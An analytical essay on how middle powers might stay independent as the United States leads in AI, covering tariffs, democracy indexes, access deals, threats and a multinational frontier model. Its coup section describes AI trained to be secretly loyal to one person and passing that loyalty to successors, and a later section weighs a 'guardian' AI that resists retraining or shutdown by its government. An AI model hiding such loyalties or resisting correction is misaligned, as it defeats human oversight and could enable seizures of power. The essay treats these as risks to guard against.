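The Trump administration has acted more deliberately toward Greenland and Canada. Shortly before taking office in January 2025, Trump refused to rule out using military force to get Greenland, and said he would use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10% tariff on Denmark and seven other European countries, which would rise to 25% in June and last until the United States could buy Greenland. Four days later he said he wouldn't use force, then dropped the tariffs after talks with NATO's secretary general. In September the United States got new bases under an agreement that left Greenland under Danish sovereignty.

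The dominant state threatened a small ally, gained something, and didn't take the territory. The threats had become harder to sustain because European governments were preparing to retaliate, American share prices had fallen, and some members of the president's own party objected. None of these pressures would work as well if the United States produced 99% of the world's output. European tariffs would then barely matter, and investors would have no reason to worry about losing European customers. Trump held back in January 2026 partly because of American politics and partly because of Europe's economic weight, which shrinks as Europe declines relative to the United States.

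Canada had to give up a law that placed a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada cancelled it two days later, just before the first payments were due. This closely resembles the case of the imaginary British cabinet that drops a tax on AI companies for fear of Washington, except that the threat to Canada was open. It was a case of dependence rather than subjection, since the United States threatened Canada's trade and not its territory. Canada also refused the larger demand that it join the United States. Nobody in its government seriously proposed doing so, and Canadians elected Mark Carney after he campaigned on a promise to stand up to Trump.

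China has used trade against its neighbours for years. In 2017, after South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, Beijing stopped group tours there and closed most of the stores in China owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the site. Chinese visits to South Korea fell by about half that year. When Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, China blocked or taxed its barley, wine, coal and other exports, and took more than four years to lift the last major restrictions. Australia found other buyers for much of this and didn't change its policies. After Japan's prime minister said in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, China told its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying its seafood.

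China has also used force, mostly short of war. Chinese ships have rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them in waters where an international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China had no historic rights. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their disputed border in 2020, and 20 Indians died. China claims self-governing Taiwan and refuses to rule out invading it.

China looks more restrained than the United States about starting wars. It last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the United States has fought several since. But China looks worse on respecting its neighbours' territory, since it has built military bases on reefs that other countries claim, while American threats against Denmark ended in a treaty. Both states cut off trade to punish decisions they dislike, and both have usually held back when the harm to themselves grew.

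Neither record is strong evidence of how China would act with a decisive lead. American forces have been near China for the whole period, so its restraint may come from fear of them. David Kang argues that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan fought only two major wars with one another between 1368 and 1841, when China was by far the strongest of them. The neighbours acknowledged China's higher rank and mostly ran their own affairs. That is a fairly encouraging precedent, though Kang's count leaves out China's many wars with the peoples of the steppe and its conquests in Central Asia. The arrangement also depended on distance, which would protect Korea much less from a ruler with AI officials.

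### Whether voters and courts can hold the leader back

Checks from American companies and officials reversed the June order, and checks from Congress helped protect Greenland. Other countries' safety therefore depends on how well American democracy works, as does Davidson's argument that many middle powers have sturdier democracies.

The best-known measurements come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Its *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. The country's score on the institute's liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy, with real elections but weaker checks on the government. The United States ranks between Slovakia and Greece, according to San Francisco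 Bay Times' *Democracy Under Trump Administration Is Deteriorating at Unprecedented Rate, New Report Finds*, so El País' *EE UU pierde el estatus de democracia liberal* (2026) overstates the decline when it puts the country on a level with Hungary or Turkey.

V-Dem asks about 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, as La Tercera's *Un declive “sin precedentes* explains. Several experts answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for those who are habitually strict or lenient. The institute then combines a score for elections, $E$, with a score for liberal protections such as independent courts and a legislature that can restrain the government, $L$:

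$$0.25\,E^{1.585} + 0.25\,L + 0.5\,E^{1.585}L$$

Because of the last term, a country can't fully make up for weak courts with good elections. In an invented example where $E^{1.585}$ stays at 0.8 while $L$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index falls from 0.785 to 0.59, or by about a quarter. The American score fell by 24%. V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, attributes that fall mainly to the president gathering power, and warned that the score would drop further if the quality of elections also declined.

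Other organisations also recorded a decline in US democracy, but a much smaller one. Wike (2026) reports in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* that Freedom House lowered the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100, a fall of about 4%, and that the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered it from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, a fall of about 3%. The indexes measure somewhat different things, and V-Dem gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about quoting V-Dem's 24% alone.

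Andrew Little and Anne Meng make a more general criticism. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at measures that don't depend on expert opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide in the preceding decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic because they hear more about democratic decline. V-Dem's researchers replied that rulers can weaken a democracy for years before they stop losing elections, and that they found little evidence of growing pessimism in their experts' ratings. Both sides could be partly right. Little and Meng's paper came out before 2025, so it doesn't show that the latest American decline is an illusion, and a count of election results would miss things like pressure on courts.

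The middle powers have a mixed record on democracy. Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Switzerland and Estonia have the highest democracy scores in the world, and Brazil and Poland are improving. But V-Dem lists Britain and Italy among ten countries where democracy has newly started to decline. It classes India as an "electoral autocracy", meaning that its elections aren't free or fair enough to count as democratic. India has about two-thirds of the combined population of India, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU. So although Davidson is probably right that many middle powers look sturdier than the United States, most people in this group live in a country that V-Dem doesn't regard as a democracy.

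### Taking over a state with AI

Democracies also rely on the fact that rulers need other people to carry out their orders, a check that no index measures well. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant. Enough members got past them to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to lift martial law. The president later lost his office.

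In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on coups. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the country afterwards. If AI systems can do both jobs, a handful of people could take over a state even if nearly everyone in it wanted to defend it.

A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson says that officials given a doubtful order for mass surveillance would question it and carry it out slowly, but developers could build AI for "complete obedience". The head of government would replace officials and soldiers a few at a time, giving a plausible reason each time, such as cost or a military emergency. Courts might object only after he no longer needed anyone who would listen to them.

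Someone at an AI company might instead train a model to be *secretly* loyal to him. It would pass its tests and behave normally for years. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass on the loyalty, and a government that put those successors into its army and ministries would be giving him control of both. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think people could hide such a loyalty well enough that ordinary testing might miss it.

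In a third route, which needs no disloyal AI, one company or ministry has much better AI than everyone else. The few people who control it can use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons, and nobody outside has anything comparable to resist with. This becomes more likely if AI begins to improve itself quickly, since a company may then keep its best systems for its own research. Davidson told Gultasli that a few hundred or a few thousand people might end up controlling the technology while everyone else knew little about it.

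Much of this is speculative. No robot army exists, and a plotter would have to keep his plan secret from colleagues who could expose it. Companies can test AI systems for hidden loyalties, and governments can require that military AI refuse unlawful orders, keep records, and answer to more than one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures like these. But a government has to adopt them before it starts replacing soldiers with robots, and the decision may fall to the people with the most to gain from a coup.

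A coup would be worse in a dominant state than anywhere else, because nobody outside would be strong enough to undo it. A large lead also makes a coup more likely. Ambitious people would try harder and take more risks to seize the dominant state than to seize a country like Norway, because success would give them a good deal of control over everyone else too.

Other countries could also fall at the same time if they relied on the same disloyal model. Canadians would have no vote in the election the coup overturned and no place in the courts that might resist it. Even a healthy democracy at home couldn't protect them from such a coup.

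Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to share their most dangerous capabilities with several groups that can check one another, such as different branches of government. They are mainly concerned with checks inside one country, but the reasoning also applies to allies. A British or Japanese institute with its own experts and real access to American models might find a hidden loyalty that American officials had missed or been told to ignore. The institute could look for one without having a model as good as the best, but it would need access that Washington and the companies couldn't easily withdraw. Allies didn't have such access in June 2026.

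## Forms of the goal and what each costs

A British minister who promises that Britain won't fall behind could mean at least five things. She might want Britain and its allies to stay strong enough to resist the leading AI state, or only want guaranteed access to frontier AI. She might settle for a binding promise that nobody will attack Britain, or for a share of the money that AI makes. Or she might want the middle powers to build their own frontier model. These goals protect people from different things, and some are much more dangerous to pursue than others.

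| Goal | What it could prevent | Whom it leaves out | Added risk of war or racing | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rough balance of power | Relative decline, dependence and subjection | Small and poor countries | High, because it means matching the leader or holding it back | The balance can shift, and a large lead is hard to reverse |
| Guaranteed access to frontier AI | Much of the decline | Countries with little to offer in return | Fairly low, though it brings AI companies more money | Yes, the leader can break the deal |
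| A binding guarantee of sovereignty | Subjection | Nobody, if it covers every state | Lower if it also reassures rivals, but a rushed hand-over to AI could be disastrous | Not if it really binds |
| A share of the gains | Poverty, but none of the three outcomes | Nobody, if it counts people | Low | Yes, unless people own something the leader can't take back |
| An independent frontier model | Dependence and some of the decline | Countries outside the project | High, because it adds a competitor | Members can stop paying, but nobody can recall a published model |

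Most of the benefits that Davidson expects for the rest of the world require a rough balance of power. But that balance is also the hardest goal to achieve, since the middle powers would have to grow almost as fast as the leader or slow it down.

Sharing the gains helps poor people the most but does the least to protect independence. In the earlier example, a leader that gave away 5.5% of its output still had about 94% of world output, so other countries were hardly better able to resist it.

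Only the guarantee of sovereignty could easily cover every country. Chips and data centres are limited, but if American AI already refuses to attack Canada, having it refuse to attack Costa Rica and Malawi requires almost nothing more of the United States. The guarantee would also protect dictators. And people who want one leading power might object that a strict guarantee would stop the Americans from closing a German laboratory that was about to release a virus. They have less reason to object to access or a share of the gains, because both would leave the leading power ahead.

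### Stage one: keeping leverage

Davidson's plan combines two of these goals. In stage one, the middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, mainly by securing access to frontier AI. In stage two, they use that leverage to get a guarantee that superintelligence won't help anyone overpower them. He thinks success at either stage would be enough, because countries that stay strong don't need the guarantee, and a reliable guarantee would protect even those that fall far behind from conquest.

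Middle powers would get their leverage by continuing to supply chips and chipmaking machines, hosting data centres for American AI companies, and buying shares in those companies. They would use so much American AI that the companies would lose a lot of revenue if access were cut off. They would also build factories, robots, batteries and solar panels, which become more useful as AI improves, and stay close enough to China that Washington couldn't assume they had no alternative.

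When a country uses more American AI, American companies have more reason to lobby on its behalf, but Washington's threat to cut off access also becomes stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies earn $5 billion a year from selling AI in Japan, and that losing access to that AI would cost Japan $50 billion. If Japan uses twice as much, the companies stand to lose $10 billion and Japan $100 billion.

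Data centres are a more promising source of leverage, because the AI companies are short of computing power. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a country able to offer a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get the same access as the American market in return. He would have the country make the deal with a company rather than with the US government, which can bring unrelated demands into the talks, as it did in December 2025 when it raised food safety standards in negotiations over a technology deal with Britain. If the US government later wanted to restrict access, the company would lobby against the restriction to avoid breaking its contracts and losing its data centres.

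Such a deal would cover models that any American business can buy. Leicht expects that foreign customers will have to meet American security standards to get the most sensitive models, which are available only to governments and selected organisations, and he thinks these standards will inevitably cover ties to China. So a country that cultivates China as an alternative in order to protect its access may lose that access. Business Standard reports that the State Department has already said countries can't be trusted partners in its supply-chain group while they take a substantive part in rival initiatives.

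Turning to China might not do much to reduce dependence either. Orange Wang reports in the South China Morning Post that a Chinese academic has urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. Japan could leave one supplier that can cut it off and end up with another. Still, two possible suppliers are better than one, and a country can keep Chinese open-source models ready to use without joining China's bloc. Beijing can't switch off a model that the country has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

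*The Race Worth Winning* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that middle powers should concentrate on using frontier AI well instead of building it. But it leaves open which contracts or institutions could make access last. It also asks how middle powers will support their citizens once revenue moves to the countries where companies build AI. Access alone wouldn't solve that problem, which is one reason to want a share of the gains as well.

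### Stage two: an AI that won't help conquer

If the United States seems to be heading for total dominance anyway, Davidson would have middle powers demand a pause. He thinks the United States might refuse, and that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. One commenter rejected this as fatalism, arguing that people could ban AGI for a very long time if they wanted to, and that middle powers would do better to fight for a ban.

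Davidson also wants the middle powers to demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries. On an optimistic view, Americans would lose little by giving up the option of seizing other countries, which isn't an important goal of theirs. They could still become as rich as they liked and keep their own country safe. In return, other countries would trade with them, leave their data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

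An AI that refuses to invade Canada in 2030 is no protection if Washington can retrain it in 2031. Davidson says a truly binding guarantee would have to survive even if the United States retrained the AI, turned it off, built a more powerful one, passed new laws or sent its armed forces to destroy the data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and he accepts that this might seem insane to the United States.

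It would also be very hard to check, because inspectors could watch the whole training run and still not know whether a determined government, helped by other AI systems, could later overpower the AI. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks the realistic path is to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which people could no longer take it back. This may be how it would happen, but it would be a bad way to make such a decision, because a parliament can't vote on giving up control permanently if nobody notices when that happens.

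The word "refuse" can mean two different things here. A *refuser* won't take part in an attack, like a soldier who won't fire on civilians. A *guardian* also prevents anyone from replacing it with an AI that would take part. A refuser doesn't rule anyone, but the American government could end its protection of Canada by retraining it. A guardian could protect Canada indefinitely, but only because it can overrule that government.

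AI systems that refuse to attack are still worth having because they could delay an attack. Suppose the US armed forces relied on thousands of AI systems that would all refuse to attack Canada. A president who wanted to attack would have to order engineers to retrain them, which would take time, and some of the engineers might tell a newspaper or a judge. Canada's allies could use the delay if they still had some leverage. The engineers' resistance would matter less once AI could do the retraining.

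Davidson's more modest proposals would help produce AIs that refuse unlawful orders. He wants middle powers to ask now to see the model specs (the documents that set out how a model should behave) of powerful AI that the US government uses, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Americans have their own reason to want this, because an AI that refuses an unlawful order to attack Ottawa is more likely to refuse one to close Congress.

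Davidson also suggests a guarantee with a time limit, under which superintelligence wouldn't help the United States crush a middle power within the next two years. This would cover a period when AI improves very fast through better software alone. The United States wouldn't need many new chips during that period, so the makers of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines would have little leverage. They would regain it afterwards, when the United States needed far more hardware.

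Having the rule lapse after two years would limit the harm if it turned out to be badly written. But it would hardly reduce the danger from an untrustworthy AI, because an AI that could resist the whole US government for two years could probably keep resisting afterwards. A commenter on Davidson's post similarly argued that a temporary hand-over may require as much trust as a permanent one, since the AI could make it permanent. The same commenter struggled to see how a hand-over could come early enough to reassure the middle powers without being reckless.

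### A guard nobody can dismiss

By Pettit's standard, Canadians are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. A refuser checks American power somewhat, by making an attack slower and harder to hide. A guardian would check it completely, so a Canadian minister could talk to an American one without fearing what the United States might do. But neither government could control the guardian, which would have more power over both countries than either government had over the other.

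A defender of the guardian could say that it enforces one rule and has no other goals. A locked door keeps people out without dominating them, because domination in Pettit's sense requires someone who can choose to interfere. An AI as simple as a lock wouldn't dominate anyone either.

The AI couldn't be that simple, though, because it would have to decide whether a blockade, a cyberattack on one bank, or a threat to cut off medicines counts as an attack. It would also have to work out whether a new AI project in Nevada was harmless research or an attempt to replace it, and stop the project if necessary. An AI that makes these judgments and can enforce them against governments is much more like a judge with an army than like a lock. Pettit would still object if its judgments were good, because he thinks a slave with a kind master is still not free.

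Pettit's condition is that people must share in imposing the terms they live under. To come closer to meeting it, the United States and the protected countries could keep a joint right to amend or dismiss the guardian, for example with the agreement of the United States and two-thirds of the others. Washington then couldn't remove the protection alone, but they could still remove the AI if they all wanted to. This would be something like Wood's global state with machines for soldiers. It would satisfy Pettit's condition much better than an AI that answers to nobody, but it requires an AI that defies one government and still obeys when enough of them agree. Nobody knows how to make an AI that reliable, so it isn't yet a good idea to demand a guardian.

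### When a threat is justified

Some of the leverage in stage one comes from threats. The most controversial threat, suggested by Davidson, is that middle powers might sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. The Dutch don't owe Americans this equipment, and they are surely entitled to stop selling it if Washington refuses to sell them AI. But selling it to China would also help China build a stronger army. This would most endanger the Taiwanese, who haven't cut anyone off and are among the people Davidson wants to protect.

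Milder threats don't have this problem. The Netherlands and Japan could slow deliveries or keep some equipment for their own projects, which would cost American companies money without arming anyone. Leicht also starts with limits on supply and treats exports to China as the extreme case.

These threats may all fail if a country makes them alone. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, points out that ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has given the Netherlands almost no leverage and has invited more American pressure. The United States can always retaliate in trade, finance or defence. Brookings notes that American export rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. guywj therefore proposes that the middle powers pool all their chokepoints and bargain for access together. This would cost far less than building a frontier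 model, and a coalition that survived the bargaining could go on to build one.

Davidson's kill switches would let allies disable or destroy American data centres. If the United States consents to them in exchange for a steady supply of chips, they resemble the hostages that rulers once exchanged to guarantee a treaty, but if Japan plants them secretly, it is preparing an attack on an ally. Even switches installed by agreement could harm people outside the dispute, such as patients in a Kenyan hospital that runs on the same data centre. A switch that two countries must turn together, and that pauses the machines for a day, would be much easier to justify than a missile.

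The switches are also hard to reconcile with stage two. If a superintelligence in American data centres protects other countries from conquest, anyone who can destroy the data centres can remove the protection. Davidson also considers putting the data centres where they're easy to attack, which would make it easier to punish a broken promise but harder to build an unbreakable guarantee.

He also wants middle powers that have nuclear weapons to keep their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He doesn't want anyone to use it, but thinks it would strengthen their position in stage two. This ability would help France more than Britain, whose missiles come from a pool shared with the US Navy. One commenter went further, saying that a country that really believed in superintelligence should start a nuclear weapons programme to make the stakes clear to the United States. If Japan and South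 Korea did this, China and North Korea might attack before the weapons were ready.

A simple calculation shows why nuclear threats are so hard to justify. Suppose a threat lowers the chance of some wrong from $p$ to $q$. The wrong does harm $A$, and carrying out the threat does further harm $C$, counting everyone it affects. If the threatening country always carries out its threat when it fails, making it reduces expected harm when

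$$q(A + C) < pA, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{C}{A} < \frac{p-q}{q}$$

If threatening to slow deliveries of chipmaking machines would cut the chance of losing access from 30% to 10%, the threat is worth making as long as slower deliveries would do less than twice as much harm as the lost access. If it would cut the chance only to 25%, they must do less than a fifth as much harm. If carrying out a threat would do a thousand times as much harm as the wrong it is meant to prevent, the threat would have to cut the 30% chance to below 0.03%, even before counting the risk of an accident. Threatening nuclear war over access to AI clearly fails this test. Threatening it to prevent a permanent conquest might pass, because the wrong is so much worse and the threat might nearly always work.

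The calculation doesn't show whether it's right to carry out a threat that has failed, when doing so may only add to the harm. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents an attack, even though retaliating would be wrong. Middle powers can mostly avoid this puzzle by making threats they would be justified in carrying out anyway. Keeping chipmaking machines for their own use is one such threat, but arming China or destroying a data centre usually isn't.

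What the middle powers demand also matters. The United States already owes it to Canadians to leave Canada alone, and can do so at little risk to itself, but nobody owes Britain 3% of world output. So a threat that would be defensible to stop an invasion can be indefensible to stop relative decline, even if it would do no more harm.

### A frontier model of their own

Middle powers could seemingly do without threats and guarantees if they built their own frontier model. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that the United States and China can exploit mid-sized economies that adopt their AI, and that economies that limit their use of it fall behind economically and militarily. Middle powers might avoid both outcomes by combining their resources.

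Leicht has set out what this would take. In *Import Imperatives*, he thought middle powers were very unlikely to build frontier AI and wanted them to import it. After the cut-off in June 2026, he argued in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI decides who is powerful and Washington is unreliable, only countries that own a frontier system can be sure of their independence. Any other strategy is a bet that one of these assumptions is wrong. He invites anyone who doubts the plan could ever work to treat the essay as a demonstration that it can't.

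He told 80,000 Hours that the project would need about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips. Governments would pay the money on the first day and couldn't get it back, so that the United States couldn't easily persuade a member to leave. They would fund a new company that worked like an American AI lab and hired engineers away from American labs. Each government would appoint one person who understood the technology to deal with the company, and would otherwise leave it alone.

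The EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join while they still hope to do better through their own ties to Washington. The cost of $125 billion a year is about half a percent of the likely founders' economic output. He compares the project to an aircraft carrier, which governments buy for security without expecting a profit.

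Although the project is meant to make its members independent of the United States, it would also need American chips at the start, and American AI to help write its software. The United States could refuse to sell either, or punish the members by withholding intelligence or support for Ukraine. Leicht thinks the coalition could use its chipmaking machines to bargain for the chips, and that Americans might not take the project seriously enough to stop it until it was too late. He expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a project that cost $500 billion in mid-2026 would cost about $900 billion by mid-2028.

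A cheaper model that stayed a few months behind the best wouldn't achieve the same thing. If the middle powers developed it independently, they would pay nearly as much for a worse model. If they copied American models, they would depend on being able to keep copying them. If they published their model, terrorists would get each dangerous capability a few months after the Americans did.

Leicht still prefers access deals, and thinks the project probably won't happen. He would change his mind if governments were willing to pay and the United States blocked the deals, for example by refusing to export chips even to data centres in allied countries. None of the five countries that came under American chip licensing in November belongs to the coalition he describes, so his condition doesn't seem to have been met yet.

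Another weakness of his design is that very few people would control the company. Leicht wants governments to interfere as little as possible because that is how successful AI labs work. But a lightly supervised company with frontier AI is just where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would expect somebody to train a secretly loyal model. Estonians might escape dependence on Washington only to depend on a company that answers to a handful of officials, at most one of them Estonian. The members could reduce this danger with independent inspectors and joint control of dangerous systems, but these would slow the company in a race it would already be losing.

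### Controlling some of it

Brookings recommends that middle powers pursue "modular sovereignty" rather than aim for the frontier. They would keep control of the parts of AI that matter most and accept dependence in the rest. Countries would share large training runs, computing power and testing, and each would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where who runs a system matters more than whether it is the cheapest or most capable.

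This may not be cheaper than Leicht's project. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than European governments have offered. But some of the money could come from existing public spending. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so committing 5% of that to the coalition's products would give its companies €100 billion a year in orders. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and major decisions would need a large majority. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly finds that an alternative to American and Chinese technology is viable only if middle powers agree on standards and pool their purchasing power.

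In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House suggests that a country can specialise, align with one superpower, share with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. Specialising works only if the country keeps what it has built. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Japan hedges by combining American chips and cloud services with its own language models. This takes a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious, but it gives Japan an alternative if one stops supplying it.

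Plans like these add less to the dangers of a race than Leicht's project would. A Japanese model for running hospitals gives American companies little reason to skip precautions. If Washington cut off frontier AI, Japan's hospitals would keep working, though its scientists might fall behind. But keeping hospitals, railways and power grids running protects a country against only some threats, and it wouldn't stop an army that could shut down every weapon in the country.

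The United States could also share control of its own effort with its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together. This could reduce the number of competitors instead of adding one, and give allied experts a chance to notice misuse of the project. It would protect the allies only if they had real votes and kept some of the technology at home. It would also leave all other countries facing a stronger bloc.

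ECFR gives more thought to people outside the club. It proposes that the EU secure access first, then open its planned AI data centres to other middle powers in return for money and access to theirs. The resources are small so far. If each of the EU's seven planned centres held 100,000 chips, together they would have less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. ECFR also wants members to export AI to poorer countries and help them build the capacity to use it, so that those countries have an alternative to American and Chinese systems. Malawi could use a second-best model from such a club to bargain for better terms from an American company, even if it never bought the model.
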